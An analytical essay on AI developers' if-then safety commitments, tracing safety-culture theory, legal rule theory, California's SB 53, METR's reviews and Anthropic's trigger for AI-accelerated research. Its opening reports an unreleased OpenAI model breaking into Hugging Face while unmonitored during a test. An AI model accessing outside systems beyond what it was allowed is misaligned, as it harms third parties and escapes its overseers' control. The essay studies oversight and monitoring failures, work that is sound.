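An incident at OpenAI in 2026 offers some evidence about practice, beyond written policy. During a test, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin quotes him as saying, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." Flight Safety Australia describes one element of a good safety culture in almost the same words, as everyone being wary and always ready for the unexpected.

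Pachocki, however, said it after the break-in. OpenAI had used its own estimate of the model's abilities to decide whether to monitor it, and a more uneasy organisation would have allowed for the estimate being wrong. This is close to Hudson's description of managers who care but do not always know. A single incident is not enough to place a company on the ladder, but it is better evidence about culture than anything in the frameworks. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its more capable models, which takes roughly 20% more computing.

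A company cannot get chronic unease by adding a paragraph to its framework. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a component to install. Culture affects which precautions people can think of and regard as legitimate, but somebody still has to take them. The paper also describes "high-reliability organizations", which Hudson equates with his generative stage. These organizations sometimes perform well despite unreliable equipment because they use what staff have learned from running the system. A framework can help modestly with this. Anthropic's policy, for example, protects staff who report breaches from retaliation, which makes them more likely to pass on unwelcome information, although others must still decide to listen.

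### How a list could stop people asking

The case against listed triggers is that a list changes what even careful people attend to. OpenAI will give a risk its full set of triggers only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Requiring measurability is sensible, since a company cannot tell when a model has reached a trigger that nobody can test. But it also means that a danger may get less attention because it is hard to measure, even if it is serious.

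There is some direct evidence that fixed procedures can misdirect attention. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive assessments at least every three months. The company found that this schedule forced teams to run frequent tests when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. A commitment meant to keep people alert to danger was making it harder to assess that danger well, even though staff apparently cared about doing so. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. The episode supports the critics' account, but the company also noticed the problem and corrected it in about a year.

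The argument continues that passing the listed tests comes to be equated with safety. Google DeepMind makes this inference explicitly, reasoning that a model below every trigger should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harmful scenarios. If the tests are accurate, this follows for the scenarios the company has analysed, but not for others. Even for the analysed scenarios it is doubtful, because in 2025 the Future of Life Institute judged companies' risk tests narrow in scope and weak in validity.

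*Safety culture for AI is important*, a post introducing a preprint on the subject, gives the blunter example of car companies cheating on emissions tests. The post argues that most safety measures turn into box-ticking if people do not care about safety, though audits and standards can help those who do. But a test can mislead even when nobody cheats. If the people at an approval meeting look mainly at whether a model reached a trigger, they can come to treat "below the trigger" as meaning "safe".

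Once the triggers are listed, people may stop asking what else could go wrong. Hudson thought the bureaucratic culture of the calculative stage was hard to leave because it is "a powerful and comfortable one". He also thought success was dangerous, because managers who see good results tend to conclude the problem is solved and cut back their efforts. Regulators can make it harder to move on, since in his view most of them prefer the letter of the law to its spirit. California's law on frontier AI may have this effect. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, which gives it a reason to follow the framework but also a reason to keep anything adventurous out of it.

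Aviation's procedures failed to make people listen in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Brundage and colleagues recount that the US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees acting for the regulator perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers who put the timetable first often overruled technical experts. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

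This resembles Westrum's bureaucratic organisation, but it is imperfect support for the case against lists, because some people at Boeing did ask the right questions and commercial pressure seems to have caused much of the damage. There is no comparable evidence that an AI developer has stopped looking for new dangers because it had a list of old ones, and without the list the same company might have looked for even fewer. The critics' claim that a list takes up time and attention, as Anthropic found, is better supported than their claim that it ends curiosity.

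### Whether triggers look backward

A strong objection from defenders is that Hudson's calculative organisation relies on past experience, whereas triggers describe events that have not happened. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" tier for capabilities that could create "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". In April 2025, when it thought none of its models could yet pose severe risks in cybersecurity, it wrote a trigger for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, met that description. A company that learned only from accidents would not have written the trigger in advance.

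Stelling and colleagues make the same point about the whole industry, contrasting AI developers with older industries whose safety practices gradually improved as they learned from accidents. Triggers are therefore clearly not calculative by Hudson's criterion about the use of the past. This matters more than a mismatch over, say, standard procedures, because he uses looking backward to distinguish the calculative stage from the generative one.

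Critics can reply that the threats behind these new events are familiar. OpenAI's main list includes only risks with an identifiable causal pathway. Google DeepMind derives its triggers from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. People knew about pathogens, poisons and computer break-ins long before language models existed, and the developers have added a judgement about how much a model might help. OpenAI explains one of its most extreme biological triggers by comparison with an existing official class of dangerous agents. When Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, it considers, among other things, how often related events have happened and how severe they were.

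The reply is accurate, and it narrows the objection. Companies set triggers for capabilities that models might reach in future, but they take the kinds of harm mostly from what people already understand. That is much more foresight than Hudson's calculative organisation shows, but less than requisite imagination calls for. It would be unfair to demand that tests measure threats nobody understands, since a tester needs some idea of what to look for, and staff at a generative company also imagine accidents based on what they know. It is fairer to ask a company to keep looking for threats it does not yet understand, and most of the twelve have promised almost nothing of the kind in writing.

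OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to rewrite its framework was a reaction both to an accident and to a trigger it had written in advance, so it does not fit neatly on either side. The accident was the break-in at Hugging Face, and a company at Hudson's reactive stage, one step below the calculative, rewrites its procedures after an accident to prevent a repeat. The trigger was the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Astra might reach according to preliminary evidence cited in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Hudson's ladder assigns one stage to a whole organisation, but a company can evidently be at a higher stage in testing for the dangers on its list than in watching its own models.

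## The view that use, not wording, decides the question

If a company can be at different stages in different parts of its work, its written framework cannot show how far up the ladder it is. That suggests a third position, between the defenders and the critics, in which the same if-then commitment can serve a calculative organisation or a proactive one, depending on how people use it. This position draws on Hudson's account of how organisations climb the ladder and on legal theorists' work on rules, though neither was about AI companies.

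### Whether a company can skip the calculative stage

The first support for the third position is Hudson's argument that no organisation can skip the calculative stage. He thought an organisation could write deliberate procedures to force itself to take safety seriously before its people's beliefs had caught up. On this account, a company that has just published its first framework ought to look calculative, and a company with no triggers would probably be lower on the ladder than this one.

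The argument doesn't show that skipping the stage is impossible. Hudson wrote only that the impossibility "appears logical, at least", and he offered no cases of organisations that had tried to skip the stage and failed. If all proactive organisations have procedures, a company must have them by the time it becomes proactive, but that doesn't mean it must first spend years applying them blindly. A young company whose staff are already uneasy could, in principle, use its procedures thoughtfully from the start, and Hudson himself thought the advanced cultures were probably easier to attain in small organisations. He also didn't expect the most advanced organisations to keep all their systems. His generative organisation has only a few procedures, which the workforce writes and builds into training.

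In *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, Goncalves Filho and Waterson found little testing of safety culture maturity models, the family that includes the ladder. They reviewed 41 publications from 2000 to early 2017, of which 28 used stages derived from Westrum's types. The main aim was to develop a model in 33 of the 41 and to validate one in only two. Eighteen reported no check of either reliability (whether a tool gives consistent results) or validity (whether it measures what it is meant to).

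The reviewers also found few attempts to explain why an organisation would move from one stage to the next. They thought it could be misleading to depict progress as steady, because employees' beliefs about safety can strengthen, fade and relapse within a short time. They quote the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who wrote in 2006 that "we know little or nothing" about whether a company can move up the scale. Hale wanted studies that followed companies long enough to find out.

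Later reviews are not much more encouraging. In *A Critical Review of Safety Culture Maturity Model Tools*, Mulyasari, Ciptomulyono and Sudiarno (2023) reviewed 52 articles and concluded that many needed better tests of validity and reliability. In *Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, Curti, Gallo and colleagues reviewed the studies published between January 2021 and March 2024 and found twelve new models, of which researchers had tested five for reliability and validated two.

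Hardly anyone has tested Hudson's order, though none of this shows that it is wrong. He reported that his table distinguished the five stages reliably, but this concerns how organisations are classified, not how they move between stages. The third position does not depend on a fixed order. It requires only the weaker claim that organisations with good safety cultures also have measurements and procedures, and Hudson could cite several studies of hazardous organisations to support that claim.

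Goncalves Filho and Waterson mention a comparison of two descriptions of the safety culture on one Norwegian oil and gas platform, one quantitative and one qualitative, which differed dramatically. If researchers with access to a platform can disagree that much about its culture, then judging a framework by how people use it is harder than it sounds. Dated, specific acts are probably safer evidence than anyone's impression of attitudes.

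### Thought in the writing and thought in the applying

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished two kinds of legal command by when somebody decides what they require. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or official settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. Rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to work out the answer in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what safe driving means and each judge has to decide. People are also more likely to act as a rule requires if they can easily find out how it applies to them.

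A trigger is a rule in this sense, whereas "release the model only if the risk is acceptable" is a standard. The frameworks mix the two, as Google DeepMind's early one did by combining fixed thresholds with case-by-case safeguards. Anthropic moved some way towards standards in its February 2026 rewrite. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now recommends that, at certain thresholds, every developer provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. People will have to decide what counts as strong when they read the argument.

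Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate matter. A rule can be simple or complicated, so adding twenty pages of procedure to a trigger does not change when the thinking happened. The people who write the rule do most of the thinking, and the people who apply it mainly check facts. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a police officer who may ticket drivers who exceed 55 miles per hour, and no others. The officer decides how fast a car was going, but not what speed should be unlawful or which speeding drivers to excuse.

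Separating the writing of a rule from its application is useful when the people applying it are busy or under pressure. It also allows a framework written with careful foresight to run for years without anyone thinking about it. Defenders and critics of if-then commitments can therefore both be right about the same company, since defenders mostly have in mind how the commitments are written and critics how they are applied.

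Schauer explains that applying a rule without thought will sometimes go wrong, however well it is written, because every rule generalises. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible, but it excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear. Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly today may fit badly in circumstances that nobody could have imagined.

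A trigger of 50% on a test can cover both too much and too little. A harmless model may score 55% because it has memorised the answers, and a dangerous one may score 40% because the testers prompted it badly. But as DeCew notes in a review of *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) did not regard rules with such faults as defective. Any rule will have them. Critics of triggers therefore have to show what the company does, or fails to do, about dangerous models that would score below one, and not merely describe such a model.

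When a rule fits a case poorly, people can treat it as a rule of thumb and depart from it whenever following it would not serve its purpose. They can follow it even when it gives the wrong result, in which case Schauer calls it "entrenched". Or they can judge each case on its merits and count the value of having a rule as one of them. Schauer places these responses on a continuum. He concludes that a rule is "a relationship or status", which exists when people treat a generalisation as binding even when it conflicts with its own purpose. Legal theory could hardly offer stronger support for the view that use decides the question, because if Schauer is right, nobody can tell from a sentence in a framework whether the company has a rule.

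A company that treats its trigger as a rule of thumb might start on safeguards when a model scores 40%, below the trigger. But it might just as easily release a model that scores 60%, above the trigger, after persuading itself that this one is harmless. The same flexibility allows both, and the commitment is supposed to rule it out above the trigger. In his book, Schauer treats rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers. A trigger takes away the power of people who want a launch to decide that a worrying result doesn't matter, and they shouldn't get that power back in the name of good judgement.

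So staff who use the commitments proactively have to apply them strictly once a model reaches the trigger and keep asking questions before that. The usual wording allows this. "If a model reaches 50%, these safeguards must be in place" does not imply that a model at 49% needs none, and staff who read it as permission to release have added the permission themselves. Google DeepMind's framework, however, does contain that permission. The wording is part of the problem there, because a team that stopped asking questions about a model below every trigger would be following the text.

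### Two companies with the same text

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have adopted identical frameworks. Both require specified safeguards to be in place before release if a model scores 50% or more on a test of how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Each company's newest model has scored 48%, up from 20% four months ago. Alder's safety team records "below trigger", and the company releases the model. Birch's team starts work on the safeguards.

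Neither company has broken its promise, but Alder has ignored most of what its tests showed. The score has been rising by seven points a month, and at that rate a model will reach the trigger in about nine days. The gap between this model's score and the trigger may also be due to chance. If the test has 100 questions, the model is only two questions short of the trigger, and chance alone would typically move a score in this range by about five points in either direction.

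Birch is doing better, but it is also late. If the safeguards take three months to build and the score rises seven points a month, work should have begun when the score was 29%, more than two and a half months ago. Birch will probably have to hold its next model back for about that long or break its commitment. With an early-warning level at 29%, even Alder would have started on time, so good wording can replace some good judgement. But whoever chose that level would have had to guess how fast scores would rise and how long the safeguards would take. Both can change, and somebody at the company has to notice when they do.

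An investigator with access to both companies could look for differences in how they handle the trigger:

- The release file at Birch would include the earlier scores, the margin of error and an estimate of when a model will reach 50%. Alder's might contain one number and a signature.
- Budgets and hiring dates would show when work on the safeguards began, and how far below the trigger the score was at the time.
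- After a score of 48%, testers might try harder to find out what the model can do, or they might rerun the test in the hope of a lower number.
- A company might revise its trigger before the results come in and give its reasons, or raise it to 60% in the week that a model scores 52%.
- Somebody may at some point have asked for safeguards on a model below the trigger, and there should be a record of the answer.

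None of these would be conclusive. Birch may have started early only because a large customer insisted. A company that knows what investigators look for can fill its files with trend lines that nobody reads. Goncalves Filho and Waterson warn that comparing organisations on their safety culture can encourage this sort of gaming. Hiring dates and spending are harder to fake than a thoughtful paragraph, so they deserve more weight.

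### Whether anyone could prove the view wrong

An outsider who has read only the published frameworks cannot tell Alder from Birch. The third position can then look impossible to refute, because its supporters can explain any outcome by how well the text was used.

That would be a fair complaint if they inferred how a framework was used from the outcome. They can avoid it by examining the records before looking at the outcome. The view then implies that, among companies with nearly identical triggers, those with Birch's habits will more often have safeguards ready when a model reaches the trigger. If those habits made no difference, or if the wording of the frameworks predicted readiness just as well, the view would be wrong. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and a clear answer would be hard to get with only a dozen frameworks published by the end of 2025.

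This view can be tested in principle, but that doesn't much help someone who has to decide today whether to trust a company. A company that wants credit for how it uses its framework has to let outsiders see that use. Until it does, they are entitled to judge the framework by its text, including any requirement to publish evidence of use.

Anthropic's current policy does fairly well on this. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic uses its Risk Reports to explain why it decided to go ahead with a model, which no other frontier developer does in a structured way. The policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of specific goals for the coming months and years. An outsider could use these to get some idea of whether work on safeguards starts early. But Williams and Freund compare the arrangement to a pupil marking their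 own homework, because Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Wording can also change how people use a commitment. According to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was that reaching a higher threshold under the old policy would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has explained the company's reasoning at length. A severe enough "then" gives people a motive to interpret the "if" narrowly, at Birch as well as at Alder. The wording leaves a great deal open, but it affects which test results people want, so it is too strong to say that use, not wording, decides the question.

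### What legal duties do to the way companies use a framework

Legal duties also affect how a company uses its framework. Hudson thought regulators could help companies at the bottom of the ladder by forcing them to adopt procedures, but got in the way further up, where companies often drop the specialised safety staff and extensive management systems that the law requires. A regulator who follows the letter of the law may also discourage an experiment that would have improved safety.

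He thought the simplest remedy was a goal-setting regime, like those in many offshore oil and gas industries, in which the regulator sets the goals and the company works out how to meet them. He would have liked to go further. His ideal regulator would praise a company for setting itself almost impossible standards, would not necessarily blame it for missing them, and might look more closely at a company that met low ones. He acknowledged that no such regime existed.

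California's SB 53 resembles goal-setting in that large developers choose their own thresholds, though they must update their frameworks at least once a year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state can fine developers that break their own frameworks, and another law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), says the fine depends on how severe the violation is.

Liability therefore depends on the gap between what a developer promised and what it did, regardless of how much it promised. This is nearly the reverse of what Hudson wanted. A company that sets a demanding trigger and misses a step can be fined, while one like Alder that sets a lax trigger and keeps to it is safe. If Birch wrote its better habits into its framework, the state could fine it for neglecting any of them, so its lawyers would probably advise leaving them out.

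How much this matters depends on enforcement, which looks weak. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments during the bill's passage cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading statements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A developer with little fear of being caught has less reason to leave ambitious promises out of its framework, but also less reason to keep the promises it makes.

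The law does produce some information about use. For each new model, a large developer must publish a report that describes its risk assessments and, in the words of an analysis for the California Legislature, "whether any denoted risk thresholds were attained". Alder and Birch would both report that no threshold was attained. Officials may learn more than the public, because developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

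The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act, does more to distinguish the two companies. Developers again choose how much risk to accept, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that they must define their risk tiers beforehand so that they cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and it is aimed at the company that raises its trigger to 60% after a score of 52%.

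The Code also covers a score just under the trigger. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reads it as requiring developers to run lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release. The full assessment must include a safety margin for gaps in the tests and for people getting around the safeguards. Alder would have to explain why a two-point margin was enough. The repeated tests would also record the score's rise from 20%.

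The firm says the lighter tests are meant to build an "always on" safety culture. Tests alone are unlikely to do that, since a company can subtract the same five points from every trigger without asking whether five is the right number. But they could still make Alder begin its safeguards sooner, which would be useful even if its staff became no more curious.

Anthropic has dealt with the legal risk by keeping two documents. In December 2025 it released a new Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said the RSP would remain a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what the law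 requires.

The compliance framework and the RSP soon differed in content. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats. The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP removed the nuclear and radiological risks and the references to cyber operations without explanation, as Williams and Freund observe. The RSP, which is voluntary, contains the more ambitious material. Its Roadmap includes, for example, a goal of launching "moonshot" research projects to reach unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic calls the Roadmap's goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that they are not hard commitments, though falling short would reflect poorly on it.

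This is quite close to the regime Hudson hoped for. The company sets high public goals and risks embarrassment, not a fine, if it misses them. Lawyers would probably have cut many of those goals from a single document that the state could enforce. But the arrangement also lets a company limit its binding document to what it is sure it will do. Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its RSP, presumably without breaching anything California could enforce. Hudson's regulator would have looked hardest at companies whose binding standards were easy to meet, but SB 53 gives no official that job.

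## Whether triggers fire before the danger or after it

Even if a company applies a trigger conscientiously, the trigger helps only if it fires while there is still time to prepare the safeguards. How early it must fire depends on how fast the company can build them, how often it tests its models and how fast those models are improving.

### How far below the danger the warning has to be

Suppose that safeguards take L months to build, that the company tests its models every T months, and that the relevant capability doubles every d months. In the worst case a model scores just under the early-warning level on one test. Nobody notices anything until the next test, T months later, and the safeguards are ready L months after that. By then the capability has doubled (L + T)/d times. To be ready in time, the company has to choose a level that satisfies

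early-warning level ≤ dangerous level ÷ 2^((L + T)/d)

The best-known figures for d come from METR, which measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In 2025 METR estimated that this length was doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's own estimate in November 2026 was still 3.6 months.

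The table gives the highest safe early-warning level, as a share of the dangerous level, for some plausible values of L and T.

| Safeguards take | Tests run every | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 30% | 10% |
| 9 months | 6 months | 23% | 6% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 7% | 0.6% |

Halving the doubling time squares the share, so a level of about a third falls to about a tenth. The bottom row is hardly a warning level. If a safeguard takes two years to build and models improve at the current rate, the company should start building it now.

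Task length is only a stand-in for danger. METR's measure covers mostly software tasks, and nobody knows how many hours of software work correspond to helping someone make a pathogen. The formula also assumes steady growth and a known dangerous level, and developers have neither. Still, the formula shows that a margin that was adequate in 2025 can be far too small a year later, even if the policy stays the same.

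A lower early-warning level also has to be measurable. If the danger began at tasks that take a person a month (roughly 160 working hours), the warning level in the top row would be about 49 hours at the old pace and 16 at the new one. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks that METR used on Anthropic's Mythos Preview took 16 hours or more, and METR called its readings in that range unstable. METR has since moved to harder tasks, but it has to keep writing new ones about as fast as models learn to do them.

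Anthropic's original sixfold margin looks small by this arithmetic. The company's current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months, and a company that tests every three months would have about seven months left to build safeguards. If progress were twice as fast, or 81-fold growth a year, the margin would last less than five months and leave about two. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities.

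### ASL-3 and the duty to rule a danger out

A company that cannot measure its margin can still act early if it adds safeguards once it can no longer rule out that a model has reached a trigger. Anthropic did this on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, a step it described as a precaution. It had not established that the model had reached the trigger for chemical and biological weapons, but it said that it could not clearly rule this out the way it had for every earlier model.

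The policy then in force encouraged this. Since October 2024 it had required "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each trigger. Poor tests delay the safeguards under an ordinary trigger, because the company waits for tests to show danger, but bring them forward when the company has to show that a model is safe.

Opus 4 is the best example so far of a trigger firing before the danger, or at least before anyone had demonstrated it. The consequences of a false alarm were also bearable. If Opus 4 was in fact harmless, Anthropic had spent money on filters it did not yet need and some users had been refused needlessly. The choice was easier because the safeguards were ready after a long effort. A company with the same doubts but no safeguards ready would have had to hold back the product.

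Eight days before the activation, however, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. That argument is reasonable for novices, but Anthropic weakened the security requirement in the same month that it activated the standard early.

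A more serious weakness came to light over a year later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document that disclosed the gap, says Anthropic had not noticed it earlier and retroactively worsened its rating for this risk. Contractors are fewer and easier to trace than the public, so the gap probably mattered less than one in the main product would have. Even so, for almost a year the company believed a safeguard was in place when part of its traffic bypassed it, and a well-timed trigger does not protect against that.

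Requiring a company to rule out a danger also becomes less informative as models improve. Once testers cannot clear one model, they are unlikely to clear its successors, so the result doesn't show whether the next model is slightly or vastly more capable. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and some information that Anthropic shared. Such judgements became central to Anthropic's trigger for AI research.

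### A trigger for AI that speeds up AI research

If AI models do much of the work of improving AI models, every other capability may arrive sooner. In the formula, doubling the pace of progress halves d and squares the share for every other trigger. A company that misses this change will set all its other early-warning levels too high.

Anthropic's first policy had no trigger for AI research. Its closest equivalent was a trigger for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded that trigger to a checkpoint, which prompted more testing but no automatic safeguards, and added a trigger for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the new trigger into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate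 the growth of effective compute.

The current version, from July 2026, has no separate trigger for entry-level research. The company can reach the remaining one without a model that could replace its researchers, if it undergoes "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, meaning two years' worth in one year.
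- The rate must be double both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

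The early versions were based on what a model could do, which testers can try to determine before the model is widely used. The acceleration test measures how fast a whole company is progressing, which shows up only after people have used the models for a while. The word "expect" partly makes up for this delay by letting the company act on a forecast. But Anthropic also dropped the level for entry-level work, which could have served as an earlier warning. The policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

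The July revision also settled a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools double the rate of progress but a chip shortage halves it, leaving the measured pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count as meeting the trigger, since the two effects might go on offsetting each other. But if the shortage ended, the company could go from normal progress to double in a few months without the trigger firing first. A flat trend may not yet be an emergency, but a company trying to gain lead time needs to know about the hidden speed-up.

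### How the evidence built up in 2026

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Much of the evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument failed to account for substantial acceleration before full automation, and recommended evidence that would serve as more of a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the outcome it is meant to predict.

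The next Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is, it rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". No available measurement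 could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was accurate but gave the wrong impression.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", meaning the trigger for AI research itself. These conclusions can both be true if the trigger is set well below the point of danger, as it should be. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

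Here Anthropic required stronger proof than it had for ASL-3. In May 2025 it acted because it could not rule out that a model had reached the trigger. In August 2026 it wrote in a private report that progress had plausibly doubled, but it did not declare the trigger met. Under the ASL-3 approach, that assessment alone would have been a strong reason to declare it. The trigger in the later policy depends on whether Anthropic has determined that the threshold is met, which again requires evidence of danger.

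METR published a second and broader study on the same day. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The evaluators did not ask to try the unreleased models.

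Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

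That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed across the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was.

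A year after the apparent change of pace, two was still well inside the statistical interval. Anyone using a trigger set at exactly double cannot wait for data like these to show whether it has been met, because the pace may have changed again by the time the interval is narrow enough.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff had no consensus on the cause. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible, so METR's guess would meet the condition even if it were much too high.

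Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, went further than her colleagues. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the findings and the policy together and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also worked out what a doubling implies about the researchers. The policy's own example helps to follow the steps:

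1. Effective compute grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better methods.
2. Doubled progress means 81-fold growth. If computing power still grows threefold, better methods have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three threefold steps in a year and so three times the old rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the researchers' work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the gain, or between four and nine times.
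4. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after several months the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the match with Cotra's figure may be a coincidence. She also simplifies by assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

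But if she is even roughly right, researchers speed up long before the pace of progress doubles. A company could gain months by setting an early-warning level at perhaps a threefold increase in researchers' output, but nobody has a good way to measure that increase. The measures that change early are mostly surveys and guesses, while the dependable ones, such as benchmark trends, reflect research finished some time ago.

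### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced in documents for investors that it had met the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law required it to file a prospectus describing its risks. Zinner traces how one passage changed over about two weeks.

In its original filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended filing of 2 November, it conceded that this had happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and had not designated any current model as exceeding it. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, Anthropic added in the amended filing that it did not plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, and that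 it was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

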